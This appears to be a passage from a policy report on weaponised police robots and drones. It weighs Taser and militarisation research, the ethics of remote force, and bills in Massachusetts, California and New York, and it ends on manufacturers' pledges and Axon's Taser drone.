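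Less-lethal weapons do much better by this calculation. Suppose a robot with a Taser kills one person in every 500 uses. Since a police shooting in the example kills 60 per cent of the time, the robot saves lives overall if it prevents more than one shooting in every 300 uses. A robot could meet that low threshold and still hurt many people whom police would otherwise have persuaded to cooperate. If officers used the Taser only on people they would never have shot, it would add deaths without preventing any.

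### Tasers in London

*The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"* (Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on what happens when police officers carry Tasers. The police force in the City of London, the capital's financial district, allowed the experiment, and Lawes was a chief superintendent there. Between June 2016 and June 2017, the researchers randomly assigned an officer with a Taser to 400 frontline shifts and compared these with 400 shifts without one. The shifts produced 5,981 incidents.

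Officers with Tasers used force 48 per cent more often than officers on Taser-free shifts. Colleagues who worked alongside them without a Taser used force 19 per cent more often. Across the whole police force, the increase was 23 per cent. Officers drew their Tasers only nine times all year and fired them twice, so almost all the extra force took other forms, which could include handcuffing and restraint.

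Ariel blames the "weapons effect", the idea that the sight of a weapon makes some people more aggressive. On this account, suspects turned hostile first and police responded. Ariel told the University of Cambridge that complaints and injuries to suspects did not increase, which suggested that police were not starting the trouble. There were five complaints on the Taser shifts, compared with nine on the other shifts.

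The assault figures provide weaker support. Suspects assaulted six officers on Taser shifts and three on the others. The researchers consider this doubling significant, but nine assaults would split at least that unevenly about half the time even if Tasers made no difference.

Another explanation is that officers with a Taser felt safer and stepped in sooner. Ariel accepts that the trial could not show why people acted as they did. If officers grew bolder because they felt protected, the trial directly supports the overuse argument. If suspects were reacting to the weapon, the trial is instead a reason to be careful about letting them see it.

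The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, objected that the City of London Police has fewer than 700 officers and an unusual job, according to PoliticsHome's *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*. That is a fair reason not to expect exactly 48 per cent elsewhere, but it is less convincing as grounds for dismissing a randomised trial with nearly 6,000 incidents.

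The London officers were on ordinary patrols, standing next to the people they dealt with. A barricaded suspect already knows that armed police are outside, so a visible weapon on a robot may have little further effect. A visible weapon might matter more on a drone that police send to routine calls. The researchers' remedy was to hide the Taser, but hiding a weapon on a robot would be a bad idea because it would add to the distrust that police in Dallas may have caused by lying about a phone.

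### Tasers in Chicago

The Chicago study is more useful for judging whether a safer weapon replaces a deadlier one. Until March 2010, only sergeants and field training officers had Tasers. The department then issued about 400 to patrol officers, aiming for one in every car. Ba and Grogger compared the change in patrol officers' use of force with the change among sergeants and field training officers, who had Tasers throughout. Their records cover 36,112 incidents from 2005 to 2015.

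In the first two and a half years, total force by patrol officers rose by just over 10 per cent, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Officers used Tasers far more and other kinds of force only a little less. In late 2012 the department bought a new Taser model and retrained its officers. After that, total force was about 14 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, and Tasers replaced both milder and harsher methods.

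By the time of the retraining, the manufacturer had added material on medical risks and officers' own legal liability. Ba and Grogger think the training mattered, but they cannot prove it because patrol officers and supervisors all took it at once. The idea fits their account of officers weighing consequences, since the new course reminded officers that using a Taser could have consequences for them.

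Neither period brought a clear fall in the use of guns. The same two economists again found no decrease in a later analysis, *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019). Tasers may still have prevented some shootings. Chicago officers used guns in 733 of the recorded incidents, which is a large number for this kind of research but still small for detecting a change. The estimates in the 2018 paper amount to a rise of about 40 per cent in the first period and a fall of about 30 per cent in the second, compared with the rate before 2010, but both could be due to chance. The margin of error for the second period runs from a fall of more than three-quarters to a rise of about a fifth.

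An earlier training exercise had a more hopeful result. As Ba and Grogger describe it, researchers gave 32 officers Tasers in addition to their usual equipment and another 32 only the usual equipment. When a role-player posed a potentially lethal threat, 17 of the officers without Tasers resorted to their guns, compared with seven of those with Tasers. Officers can evidently use Tasers in place of guns in an exercise, but the Chicago results are a reason to doubt that they reliably do so on the street.

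The Chicago results on injuries are the most relevant to the question about robots. Tasers made officers less likely to get hurt in an incident but made no measurable difference to how often suspects got hurt.

A robot would take officers further out of danger than a Taser, which has a range of up to about 30 feet. But a patrol officer can draw a Taser in a second, while a bomb robot arrives in a truck with specialists and a supervisor. Chicago's experience with Tasers is therefore a poor guide to how police would use a bomb squad's one robot, though it would be more relevant if a department bought a fleet of drones with pepper spray.

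Police can also reduce force without giving officers new equipment. In a randomised trial in an English police force, conflict management training cut the use of force without putting officers at greater risk of harm, according to King's College London's *Police use of force study finds significant reductions through new training*.

### Surplus military equipment

Researchers disagree about whether surplus equipment from the Pentagon's 1033 program makes police kill more people.

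The economist Federico Masera thinks it leads to more force. Police departments have to inspect surplus military equipment at a depot and pay to move it, so those near a depot tend to take more. The depots filled up after American forces began leaving Iraq and Afghanistan. In *Police safety, killings by the police, and the militarization of US law enforcement*, Masera (2021) compared departments that were equally far from a military base but at different distances from a depot. He estimated that the equipment led to 64 extra killings by police a year, or 8.4 per cent of police killings with firearms after 2010, and had no effect on other killings.

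Masera also found that officers became less safe, with about 12,400 more assaults on them a year and 2,650 more injuries. The harm occurred during disturbance calls, robberies, burglaries and drug raids. This may be because officers with better protection go into situations they would once have avoided. In the invented example, this would be like police taking the robot to 2,000 standoffs instead of 1,000.

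Lawson also found that the number of civilians killed rises with a department's military equipment. But Masera's review of earlier work includes one study in which the equipment made officers safer but had no effect on killings, and another in which it affected neither.

Some of the disagreement comes from bad data. Influential early papers used figures for whole counties, although individual departments receive the equipment. When Gunderson and colleagues redid the analysis by department, the apparent fall in crime disappeared, as the political scientist Mummolo explains in *Re-evaluating police militarization*. Another political scientist, Kenneth Lowande, examined 3.8 million inventory records. More than 15,000 controlled items vanished from police inventories in a typical three months, according to the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime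 nor risk police safety* (2020).

Lowande then looked at several hundred departments that had to return equipment the Obama administration recalled in 2015. Afterwards, their violent crime and officer safety were essentially the same as in similar departments. He did not test whether police killed fewer people. The university adds that the poor records also undermine studies that blame the equipment for police violence. Masera's later paper uses department-level figures, but it adds up what each department received over the years, so lost and returned items may still distort the totals.

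On balance, the claim that this equipment protects officers is poorly supported. One careful study supports the claim that it increases killings, but there is considerable doubt about it.

Even a firm result would be hard to apply to robots. More than half the equipment by value was vehicles, and most of the rest was weapons and gear such as rifles, night-vision goggles and body armour. Like an unarmed robot, armour protects an officer without hurting anyone, whereas a rifle can hurt people and doesn't shield the officer. Masera's estimate combines the effects of both. A study that separated them would be more relevant to robots than anything published so far.

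### Experiments on killing at a distance

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to kill people, so the psychologist Abraham Rutchick asked students to kill ladybirds with a convincing but fake crushing machine. Students in a different room from the machine tried to kill more ladybirds than those beside it, according to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*. Believing that the machine was in another state made no significant further difference, so the effect seemed to come from feeling removed rather than from the number of miles.

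Rutchick's university announced the result as *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (CSUN, 2017). A repeat of the experiment, which he also worked on, gave a less clear result. For *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026) told 205 students to kill between two and ten ladybirds. On average, students beside the machine killed 4.4 more than the minimum and students in another room killed 5.0 more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The remote students felt less bad about it, scoring 5.1 on a nine-point scale of negative feeling, compared with 5.9 for those beside the machine.

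Students who felt less bad also killed more, and the researchers suggest that distance may increase killing indirectly, by making people feel less bad about it. But they asked about feelings only after the task. Students who killed a lot may never have minded, or may have talked themselves into not minding.

In *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* (2016), Petras, ten Oever and Jansma had half of their 30 volunteers shoot virtual soldiers and spare virtual civilians, sometimes from about two metres away and sometimes from high above. These volunteers' brain activity suggested that they were less aroused when looking down from a distance, but they did not shoot noticeably faster from there and made few mistakes from either position. The instructions told them whom to shoot, so the experiment could not show whether distance makes people more willing to choose to shoot.

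The most striking evidence with human victims comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s. An authority figure told volunteers to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. About 65 per cent continued to the strongest shock when the victim was in another room, compared with 30 per cent when they had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate. The victim was an actor, and the volunteers were obeying orders, as a police operator might be.

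Research on military drone crews suggests that remote killing may also be easier to live with. Petras and colleagues cite an Air Force study in which 4 per cent of drone operators screened positive for a high risk of post-traumatic stress, compared with estimates of 12 to 17 per cent for veterans of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan. However, Katz and colleagues note that operators who watch a target for a long time can learn about the target's family and daily routine. A police operator may also spend hours watching one frightened man, and could become more reluctant to hurt him.

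Together, the experiments are better evidence that distance makes harming someone feel less bad than that it leads trained people to do more harm. None tested police officers who had a supervisor beside them, a negotiator talking in the background and an investigation to expect afterwards.

### Strawser's duty and Kahn's paradox

Philosophers of war have had a similar debate about drones. Bradley Strawser, a philosopher and former Air Force officer, argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that armies have a duty to use them. He reasoned that a commander who orders someone to do something worthwhile must not expose that person to a deadly risk that doesn't help achieve it. He compared drones to bomb-disposal robots. If a robot can defuse the bomb as well as a soldier can, it would be wrong to send the soldier.

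The duty applies only if the mission is just and the safer method is not worse in other ways, for example by killing more civilians.

In policing, Strawser's principle strongly supports sending robots to inspect bombs, search buildings and deliver telephones, but it gives much weaker support for arming them. A soldier's mission may be to kill the enemy, but a police officer's is to protect people and, if possible, make an arrest. If officers can arrest a man by waiting behind a wall, they can avoid the risk without killing him. The principle supports using an armed robot only when someone has to use force at once and the robot would endanger bystanders no more than an officer would.

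In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), Yale law professor Paul Kahn argued that soldiers who have done nothing wrong may kill one another because each is defending himself against the other. If one side can kill without risk, that justification no longer holds. A country wants to protect its own soldiers, but the better it does so, the less right they have to kill enemy soldiers who cannot threaten them. Kahn concluded that riskless war starts to resemble policing, in which only the guilty should suffer harm.

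Kahn thought soldiers must face mutual risk to be justified in killing, but police don't need to. A police sniper may shoot a hostage-taker who doesn't know the sniper is there, because the sniper is defending the hostage. Hardly anyone thinks the sniper should first step into the open. Guilt alone doesn't justify killing, so Micah Johnson's murders could not have justified the bomb without the danger he still posed.

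Part of Kahn's worry carries over to policing. When force is risky for the people who use it, they have a reason to ask whether they need it. A commander who would have to send six officers through a door may decide to give the negotiator another hour. With an armed robot outside the door, the commander may start to see that hour as a waste of time. Strawser responds to the military version of this worry by arguing that any technology that gives one side an advantage could tempt it into bad wars, and that keeping soldiers in danger is a poor way to prevent them.

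Nobody should endanger officers just to make them careful, and in policing it might not even work. Danger discourages officers from storming a building, but it also makes them quicker to shoot once they are inside. An unarmed robot avoids much of this problem. It can go to the door in an officer's place, and a commander who still wants to use force has to put people at risk and justify doing so. But when force cannot wait, an officer may have to take a risk that an armed robot could have taken.

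## What do laws and police policies forbid, and what do they leave open?

An unarmed robot gives officers most of the protection that an armed one would, so the simplest rule would be to keep weapons off police robots. But Matthew Guariglia of the EFF told Governing that most departments have no standards or policies on how they may use drones and robots. He is a campaigner and did not cite a count, but there is some evidence for his claim. Dallas police had no rule when they built their bomb, and many of the policies California departments wrote under AB 481 were vague about armed robots.

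Legislators and campaigners have since drafted many rules, and they disagree openly about how much force to forbid. The rules also differ in whether they ban a kind of equipment or a kind of act. This difference gets much less discussion, but it often determines whether a rule would have stopped a particular incident.

### How much force to forbid

The American Civil Liberties Union wants police robots to use no force. The rule it recommends to communities, which the ACLU of South Dakota has published, would ban weapons meant for use against people and "pushing, nudging, or pressing" by an unarmed robot. Bomb-disposal robots would remain legal.

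The EFF also wants to ban cities from buying weaponised robots and drones. A ban on buying is easier to enforce than a ban on use because a city council can check purchase records. But it would not have applied in Dallas, where the city bought an unarmed robot and officers armed it themselves, so the EFF wants a separate rule against using multi-purpose robots to hurt people.

The Policing Project would let a robot touch a person only in cases such as protecting someone during a rescue. Isaacs described its position to Governing as a moratorium, because weaponised robots might someday be appropriate but "the evidence isn't there" yet. A moratorium forbids the same things as a ban while it lasts. It would be hard to end because nobody can find out whether armed robots replace gunfire until some department arms one.

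A bill in Congress would start a trial of that kind with drones. According to the Office of Senator Jim Justice, a West Virginia Republican, it would set up a pilot programme to review police drones with "non-lethal devices" in emergencies such as shootings and hostage-takings. He introduced it on 15 April 2026, and BillSponsor (2026) lists no action on it since. The Federal Aviation Administration would run the programme, although it knows much more about whether drones are safe to fly than about whether police should have used force.

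In the *Accountability* section of its framework, the Policing Project also argues that regulation should list in detail what police may do with robots, rather than leave the choice to individual departments or officers. A list of permitted uses has a big advantage over a list of forbidden ones because uses nobody anticipated, like the Dallas SWAT team's, stay forbidden until someone approves them.

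San Francisco forbids only deadly force by robots, so its police can still use them to deliver gas or pepper spray. The policy its supervisors first approved would have allowed deadly force as a last resort if one of three senior officers agreed. This kind of policy restricts police the least, because the Constitution already limits deadly force to serious threats. It mostly adds requirements to consider alternatives and get a senior officer's approval.

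### Massachusetts bill H.5444, clause by clause

Massachusetts has come closest to a new statewide law. Its bill, H.5444, would apply to everyone in the state, not only the police.

Under clause (a), anything "designed" to kill, injure or incapacitate a person, or to threaten to do so, counts as a weapon. The clause's examples include firearms, explosives, impact projectiles and chemical irritants. The bill therefore treats both tear gas and bombs as weapons, and does not distinguish between lethal and less-lethal force.

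The word "designed" could create a loophole. Manufacturers design disrupters to break up bombs and powered spreaders to open cars. If officers fired a disrupter at a person, their lawyers could argue that the robot had never carried a weapon. A court might well reject this argument, because some disrupters fire shotgun rounds and the drafters evidently thought the police needed an exemption to use them. Oakland's policy avoids this dispute by forbidding officers to use the disrupter on a person.

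Clause (b) makes it a crime to knowingly make, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate an armed robot. A first offender would serve at least 18 months, without parole, and could get up to five years. A fourth offence would bring 10 to 15 years.

Clause (c) restricts acts rather than equipment. Nobody may use a robot, armed or not, to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone or physically restrain them. It applies to people "whether or not acting under color of law", so it includes police using their official powers. The officer who drove a robot on top of a suspect in Lubbock would have committed a crime under this clause. An officer who knocked the man over with the robot and then drove it away might not have, because the clause covers holding a person but not hitting one (ordinary assault law would still apply). The clause also makes no exception for using a robot to hold back somebody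 about to jump off a roof, a use that the Policing Project's framework would probably allow.

Clause (d) exempts the US military, the National Guard and defence contractors doing contract work. The state attorney general could also grant waivers, for example for education or entertainment. It would be hard to argue that drones that pepper-spray intruders in a school are "solely for educational" purposes, so the kind of system Florida has bought would probably be illegal in Massachusetts. Rules that bind only the police would not cover this system, because its pilots work for a private company.

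Clause (e) sets out what police may do with an armed robot or one with a disrupter:

- They may destroy, defuse or dispose of explosives.
- They may destroy property when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury.
- They may test the equipment and train with it for permitted uses.

The exemption does not require the property to be empty. In Dixmont, police could have relied on it to send in their explosive charge, since a man was shooting and they were aiming at a wall. The house collapsed with him inside. The drafters could have closed this gap by requiring police to know that nobody was within range of the blast, or by excluding force likely to injure a person.

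The clause on training, clause (iii), appears to contain a drafting mistake. It permits training for the uses in "clauses (ii) and (iii)", so it refers to itself and omits clause (i), which covers bomb disposal. Read literally, the bill lets police practise blowing up doors with a robot but not disposing of bombs. A prosecutor would be unlikely to charge a bomb technician for practising, but the cross-reference should be corrected because the bill carries an 18-month minimum sentence.

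Under clause (f), police need a warrant to send such a robot onto private property if an officer would need one to enter. This adds little to existing law. During an armed standoff, police can often enter without a warrant because of the emergency, in which case they could also send in the robot without one.

Clause (g) lets any individual sue over a violation and recover legal fees. Clause (h) requires every police agency to file quarterly reports with the state on each use of an armed robot or disrupter, and requires the state to publish the information once a year. Each report must give the target, the objective, the permitted reason and whether police had a warrant, but it need not mention whether anyone was hurt. The duty covers only robots with a weapon or disrupter, so a department that pinned a man under an unarmed robot would not have to report it.

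Clause (i) requires the state's public safety secretary to write regulations on the permitted police uses. The secretary could use them to narrow the property exemption or to interpret it broadly.

### How the press described the bill

News reports made the police exemption sound much wider than it is. The Athol Daily News reported that police could still use weaponised robots "for bomb disposal or imminent threats". Winchester News (2026), in an article about Michael Day, who presented the bill on the House floor, wrote that police could use them "to respond to imminent threats". Mintz gave its clients a similar account.

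All three descriptions of the exemption left out the word "property". The Dallas bombing would have been legal under the exemption they described, but a crime under the bill's text, because the officers were trying to kill a man rather than destroy property. If the bill passes, many officers will learn about it from a summary, so it is especially important that summaries describe this exemption precisely.

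The bill would require a warrant for sending a drone or other robotic device onto private property only if the device carries a weapon or disrupter. It would not require one for a drone with only a camera, which is what police nearly always fly. Both newspapers also exaggerated this clause by saying police would need a warrant before sending drones onto private property, and Winchester News wrote that it covered "any drones or other robotic devices".

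### What the Senate did

The Massachusetts House passed H.5444 by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. The Senate read the bill the next day and sent it to the Committee on Ways and Means, according to LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026). The Massachusetts Legislature's page for the bill, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology*, still listed it there in mid-July, and a copy of the LegiScan record from 2 September showed no further action. The Senate's own version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025), was in the same committee at the end of June.

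Formal sessions ended on 31 July. Progressive Mass' *What Happened on the Last Day of the Formal Legislative Session?* (2026) explains that the two chambers had adopted rules that made it easier to finish bills after that date if they had already appointed negotiators. Those rules would hardly have helped a bill the Senate had not voted on, since there was no Senate version to negotiate over. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026) reports that neither chamber held a roll call in the last week of November.

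The Senate appears to have only sent the bill to a committee. It could still pass in an informal session before the new legislature meets in January, but one objecting member can usually stop a bill there. John Gaskey, the only representative who voted against it in May, did not explain why. Legislators have filed similar bills in every session since 2017, the Athol Daily News reported, and they will probably file another.

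### California's bill and the governor's veto

California's legislature had already passed a bill much like this one. Akilah Weber, an Assembly member from San Diego, wrote the bill, AB 2681. Its sponsor was Boston Dynamics, a robot manufacturer that had pledged not to arm its own robots. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's analysis, *AB 2681* (2024), describes a ban on making, modifying, selling, transferring or operating armed robots. Police could use them only to dispose of explosives, to train for that work, or to destroy property when there was an imminent, deadly threat to people. According to the analysis, police could not lawfully repeat what Dallas police had done.

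The committee's staff also wondered whether the bill would outlaw *BattleBots*, a contest in which home-built robots attack each other with blades and flamethrowers. (The Massachusetts waiver for entertainment would take care of this.)

The Assembly approved the bill 71 to 0, and no senator voted against it, according to ACLU California Action (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) supported the aim of restricting armed robots but objected that the bill would also stop police from using robots to deliver less-lethal force. He wrote that police sometimes do this to drive armed, barricaded suspects into the open or to protect officers.

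Newsom was right about what the bill would do. Its definition of a weapon included stun guns and chemical agents, and it did not exempt police who used those on people. Police Magazine (2024) overstated the restriction when it relayed a report that the bill had no exception for law enforcement. The version the Senate committee analysed in June had one, but it would not have helped an officer who wanted to send tear gas into a motel room.

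The ACLU's reply did not really answer Newsom. Its staff condemned "killer police robots" and accused him of putting "the whims of the police lobby" ahead of residents' safety. But Newsom had defended the use of tear gas, not killing, and the Senate committee knew of no opposition to the bill in June, so if police groups fought it, they did so later or out of public view.

The ACLU could have made a better argument. Under a ban on gas from robots, officers could still fire gas through a window themselves, but they would have to come within range of the suspect to do it. Legislators have to weigh that danger against the risk that officers would gas people more often if it were safer and easier. The Taser research from London and Chicago gives some reason to expect this. Reasonable people could support or oppose the ban.

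The way the dispute ended is harder to defend. Newsom could have asked for a bill that banned lethal weapons on robots and left tear gas alone, but his veto message did not propose one. The veto left California police free to arm robots with lethal weapons if their local elected body approved, although the whole legislature and the governor had just endorsed some kind of restriction.

### Three bills in New York

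New York City Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez introduced the Asimov Act on 30 April 2026. (In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, robots may not injure human beings.) *NYC Council Introduction 871* (2026), a page on the bill tracker intro.nyc, lists the bill as in the Committee on Public Safety. The act would forbid the NYPD from using or threatening to use an armed robot, and from using any robot in a way that is "substantially likely to cause physical injury". The second ban also applies to unarmed robots, so officers could not avoid it by arguing that a heavy robot is not a weapon.

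An earlier version from March 2021, which Human Rights Watch urged other cities to copy, applied only to uses likely to cause "death or serious physical injury". Removing "serious" widened the rule from something close to a ban on deadly force to a ban on most force.

The NYPD's own policy already forbids most of what the bill would ban. Eleni Manis of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, supports the bill because it would make the existing ban permanent, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*. That would matter because the NYPD can add new uses for its robots by writing an addendum to its policy, whereas only the council could amend a city law.

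The policy is stricter than the bill on one point. It forbids officers to immobilise a suspect with a tactical robot, while under the bill they could argue that pinning someone gently was not substantially likely to injure him. The bill also does not cover drones.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the executive law* (2025), a bill by Senators Jabari Brisport and Julia Salazar, goes much further. It would forbid police agencies to authorise the use of a robot "in any manner that can potentially cause injury". Almost any machine with motors can do that, and the NYPD warns in its own policy that people can get hurt if its robots fall over or pinch their fingers. The bill would also forbid surveillance by robot, which it defines as "any observation or monitoring of civilians", and it contains no exception for bombs. A rule this broad gives up the benefits of police robots to avoid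 the harm. Taken literally, it would have stopped the Maine deputies from sending in a robot with a cellphone, because they used its sensors to find out which room the man was in.

The New York State Senate's S3133, *An Act to amend the general business law*, resembles the bills in Massachusetts and California. It would prohibit robots and uncrewed aircraft with weapons on them. Civilians would face penalties of $25,000 to $100,000 and could not use a robot to restrain anyone, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. Officials could still use armed robots on explosives, or to destroy property if they saw an imminent threat to life. Police would have to disclose these uses.

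Its sponsors, Senator Jeremy Cooney and Assemblyman Clyde Vanel, first introduced a version in 2024. They said then that New York could be the first state to pass such a law, according to the New York State Assembly's *NYS Assemblyman Clyde Vanel and Senator Jeremy Cooney Introduce NYS Responsible Robotics*. The current bill returned to the Senate's consumer protection committee in January 2026, and FastDemocracy's *Prohibits robots and uncrewed aircraft equipped or mounted with weapons* (2025) lists no votes on it.

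### State laws on armed drones

Some states restricted armed drones years before anyone proposed these bills. When North Dakota passed its drone law in 2015, Oregon, Virginia and Wisconsin had already banned weaponised drones outright, according to the ACLU. Florida, Tennessee and Utah had drone laws that did not mention weapons.

North Dakota's law bans "lethal weapons" on police drones but does not mention less-lethal ones. The bill originally banned all weapons, but a lobbyist friendly to the police and the drone industry got the wording changed at the last minute, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts. The change removed the words that would have stopped police from putting Tasers or tear gas on drones, and it did not require them to seek anyone's approval. Nine years later, Newsom had to veto an entire bill to protect the same kind of force.

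A law about drones does not cover a robot on tracks, so Dallas police could still have used theirs if Texas had copied Oregon's ban on armed drones. The Asimov Act has the opposite gap. It leaves out drones, and the number of police drones is growing much faster than the number of ground robots.

Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* on 30 November that many lawmakers and residents were realising they had "no laws protecting them" from armed police drones and robots. This is close to true for ground robots, but too strong for drones in Oregon, Virginia and Wisconsin. Popular Science also mentioned two bills that had not passed: one in Montana to stop anyone from arming a robot, and one in Rhode Island to stop police from acquiring robot dogs and drones, even unarmed ones.

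### Five cases under three rules

The table applies the ACLU's recommended rule, the text of H.5444 and San Francisco's ban on deadly force to five uses of a police robot, as if each rule had been in force at the time and place of each use.

| Use of the robot | ACLU's ban on all force | H.5444 | San Francisco's ban on deadly force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing a disrupter at a bomb | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
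| Setting off a breaching charge on an occupied house | Unclear | Allowed if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury | Probably forbidden |
| Releasing tear gas to drive out a suspect | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Pinning a suspect | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed unless it risks death or serious injury |
| Killing the Dallas gunman with a bomb | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

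All three rules would have prevented the Dallas killing without interfering with bomb disposal. San Francisco's rejected last-resort policy would probably have allowed the killing, and it did not restrict gas or pinning.

Under H.5444, an officer could go to prison for releasing tear gas from a robot, but could legally use a robot's breaching charge to blow a hole in a house with people in it. San Francisco's rule is much milder overall but probably stricter on breaching charges, because California's definition of deadly force includes a charge that could easily kill the person behind the wall, even if the officers were aiming only at the wall. The ACLU's rule would apply only if a blast aimed at a wall counts as force "against people", and the police in Philadelphia and Dixmont would have said that it does not.

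A legislature could settle this by forbidding police to use a robot in any way that creates a substantial risk of injuring someone, and then listing exceptions. The Asimov Act comes close to this, but its phrase "substantially likely" would let police dispute how likely an injury was. An officer who doesn't know where the suspect is could claim that the charge was unlikely to hit him, and in a large house that claim would be plausible.

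### Who would notice a violation

Police would usually be the first to know that they had broken one of these rules, and under most of the rules they also write the record. In Massachusetts, the agency that used the robot would file the report, which has to give "the permitted reason for use". An officer who used an armed robot for a forbidden reason would therefore have to admit it on the form or give a more acceptable reason.

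The NYPD logs the date, time, place, purpose, operator and authorising officer of each deployment, but it does not keep video or sound from its tactical robots. Discarding the recordings protects the privacy of people whose homes the robots enter, but it also destroys what may be the best evidence of what happened to those people. The Policing Project recommends regular audits, which could catch a deployment that nobody authorised. Without video, an auditor would have trouble finding out what the robot did inside.

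A killing by a police robot would come to light even without a reporting rule, but gas, pushing and pinning are easier to miss. A ban on all force covers these acts too, so it needs better records than a ban on deadly force alone. H.5444 could require police to report every time a robot touches or injures a person, whether or not the robot is armed.

### What happens to someone who breaks the rule

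The penalties range from prison to nothing in particular.

| Rule | Penalty in the text |
|---|---|
| H.5444, armed robot | At least 18 months' imprisonment for a first offence |
| H.5444, restraint by robot | Up to two and a half years, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, for a first offence |
| AB 2681 (vetoed) | A fine of $1,000 to $5,000 before surcharges |
| NYPD policy | "Administrative and potentially criminal penalties" |
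| Brisport and Salazar's bill | None |

California's surcharges would have raised the fine to between about $4,100 and $20,500, by the Senate committee's figures. A fine of that size might deter a hobbyist from putting a flamethrower on a robot, but it would add little to the consequences for an officer who killed someone unlawfully, who could already face a homicide charge. The bill would probably have affected police mainly before any robot was used, when a city lawyer told the department that arming it was illegal.

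The penalty in Massachusetts's H.5444 may be too harsh to enforce against police. If H.5444 had applied in Dallas, the officer who drove the robot would have faced at least 18 months in prison for killing a man who had just murdered five of the officer's colleagues. The Dallas district attorney thanked the officers for their courage, and a prosecutor with that attitude is unlikely to seek a mandatory sentence. Even if one did, jurors might refuse to convict. Legislators who want the rule to restrain police as well as civilians might do better with a lighter penalty that prosecutors and juries would be willing to impose.

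The bills also differ in whom they hold responsible. H.5444 would punish the person who possesses or operates the armed robot. A chief who ordered its use could be charged as an accomplice, but the operator is the obvious defendant. Brisport and Salazar's bill instead forbids a police agency to "authorize" the use, which puts the duty on the people with authority to make lethal decisions. That is a better place for it, but the bill sets no penalty, so someone would have to persuade a court to enforce the ban.

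The lawsuit clause in H.5444 may be the most useful enforcement tool in any of these texts, because it does not depend on the police or a prosecutor. San Francisco, by contrast, expressly refuses to pay damages for violations of its equipment ordinance. Under the Massachusetts bill, a person gassed by a robot could sue without showing that the force was unreasonable. They would only have to prove that the robot carried a weapon and that no exemption applied. The clause also covers court orders, so a resident might be able to stop a department from keeping an armed robot before it hurt anyone. The bill does not mention immunity for officials, which police who lost on the facts would almost certainly claim.

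## Can manufacturers, buyers and hardware design keep weapons off robots?

Manufacturers and buyers can act before anyone breaks a ban on armed robots, while prosecutors and courts can enforce it only afterwards. They can refuse to make, sell or pay for robots that carry weapons, or choose designs that are hard to arm. These safeguards don't rely on the judgement of the officer at the scene, but all of them can be undone, some much more easily than others.

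### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022 six robotics companies promised in an open letter not to arm their robots. Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot, signed it with Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree, a Chinese company that also makes robot dogs. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, was worried about "makeshift efforts by individuals" to arm robots that anyone could buy, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022).

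*Robotics companies call on policymakers not to allow weaponised robots* (ProcessOnline, 2022) contains the full letter, in which the companies pledged not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software for them, and not to support anyone else who did. They also pledged to review customers' intended uses "when possible" and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk.

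The pledge's signatories also wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. A bomb-squad robot with a disrupter is one of those technologies, so the pledge hardly affects the kind of machine Dallas police used. Remotec, which made that machine, did not sign. Neither did Ghost Robotics, which makes robot dogs that arms manufacturers have fitted with guns. Its chief executive, Jiren Parikh, told TechCrunch that the company sells only to the United States and its allies but is "not going to dictate" what government customers do with the robots, according to an article reposted on cur.at.

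Any of the six companies could abandon the pledge at any time, though doing so would cause some embarrassment and perhaps lose it some customers. Boston Dynamics has made its promise harder for buyers to ignore by putting it in its terms of use, which prohibit weaponisation even for government customers, according to the company's *Ethical Principles*. Seattle's bomb squad, which owns a Spot, could presumably lose repairs and software updates if it armed the robot. But Boston Dynamics would have to find out first, and it could choose to ignore a violation by a big customer. Someone who bought a used Spot might never have agreed to the terms.

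Open Robotics has even less control, because it develops ROS, free software that many robot makers build on, under licences that let almost anyone use the code for almost anything. In its *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022), Open Robotics admitted that it would be "difficult, if not impossible" to keep its software out of weapons, and could promise only that its own staff would not help weaponise robots.

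In July 2022, three months before Unitree signed the pledge, a video appeared of one of its robot dogs firing a gun. Alexander Atamanov, a Russian hoverbike maker, had armed it, according to Military Times' *Robotics companies don’t want robots weaponized* (2022). An earlier pledge would probably not have prevented this. A company that reviews a customer's plans has to rely on what the customer tells it, and it cannot control how the robot is used once the customer resells it.

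Nearly three years after the pledge, Boston Dynamics was still worried about such videos. Kelly Peterson, one of its lawyers, told Massachusetts legislators that people had mounted machine guns on robot dogs and were selling robots with flamethrowers, as Wessling (2025), in *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*, reported. The company has backed state bans partly for this reason. (It also has a commercial interest in them, since a law would bind competitors that never signed anything.)

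### Axon's Taser drone

Axon, formerly Taser International, had an outside ethics board when it tried to arm a drone. The board's twelve members included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, and had already persuaded the company to keep facial recognition off its body cameras. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) describes how the board's relationship with Axon broke down.

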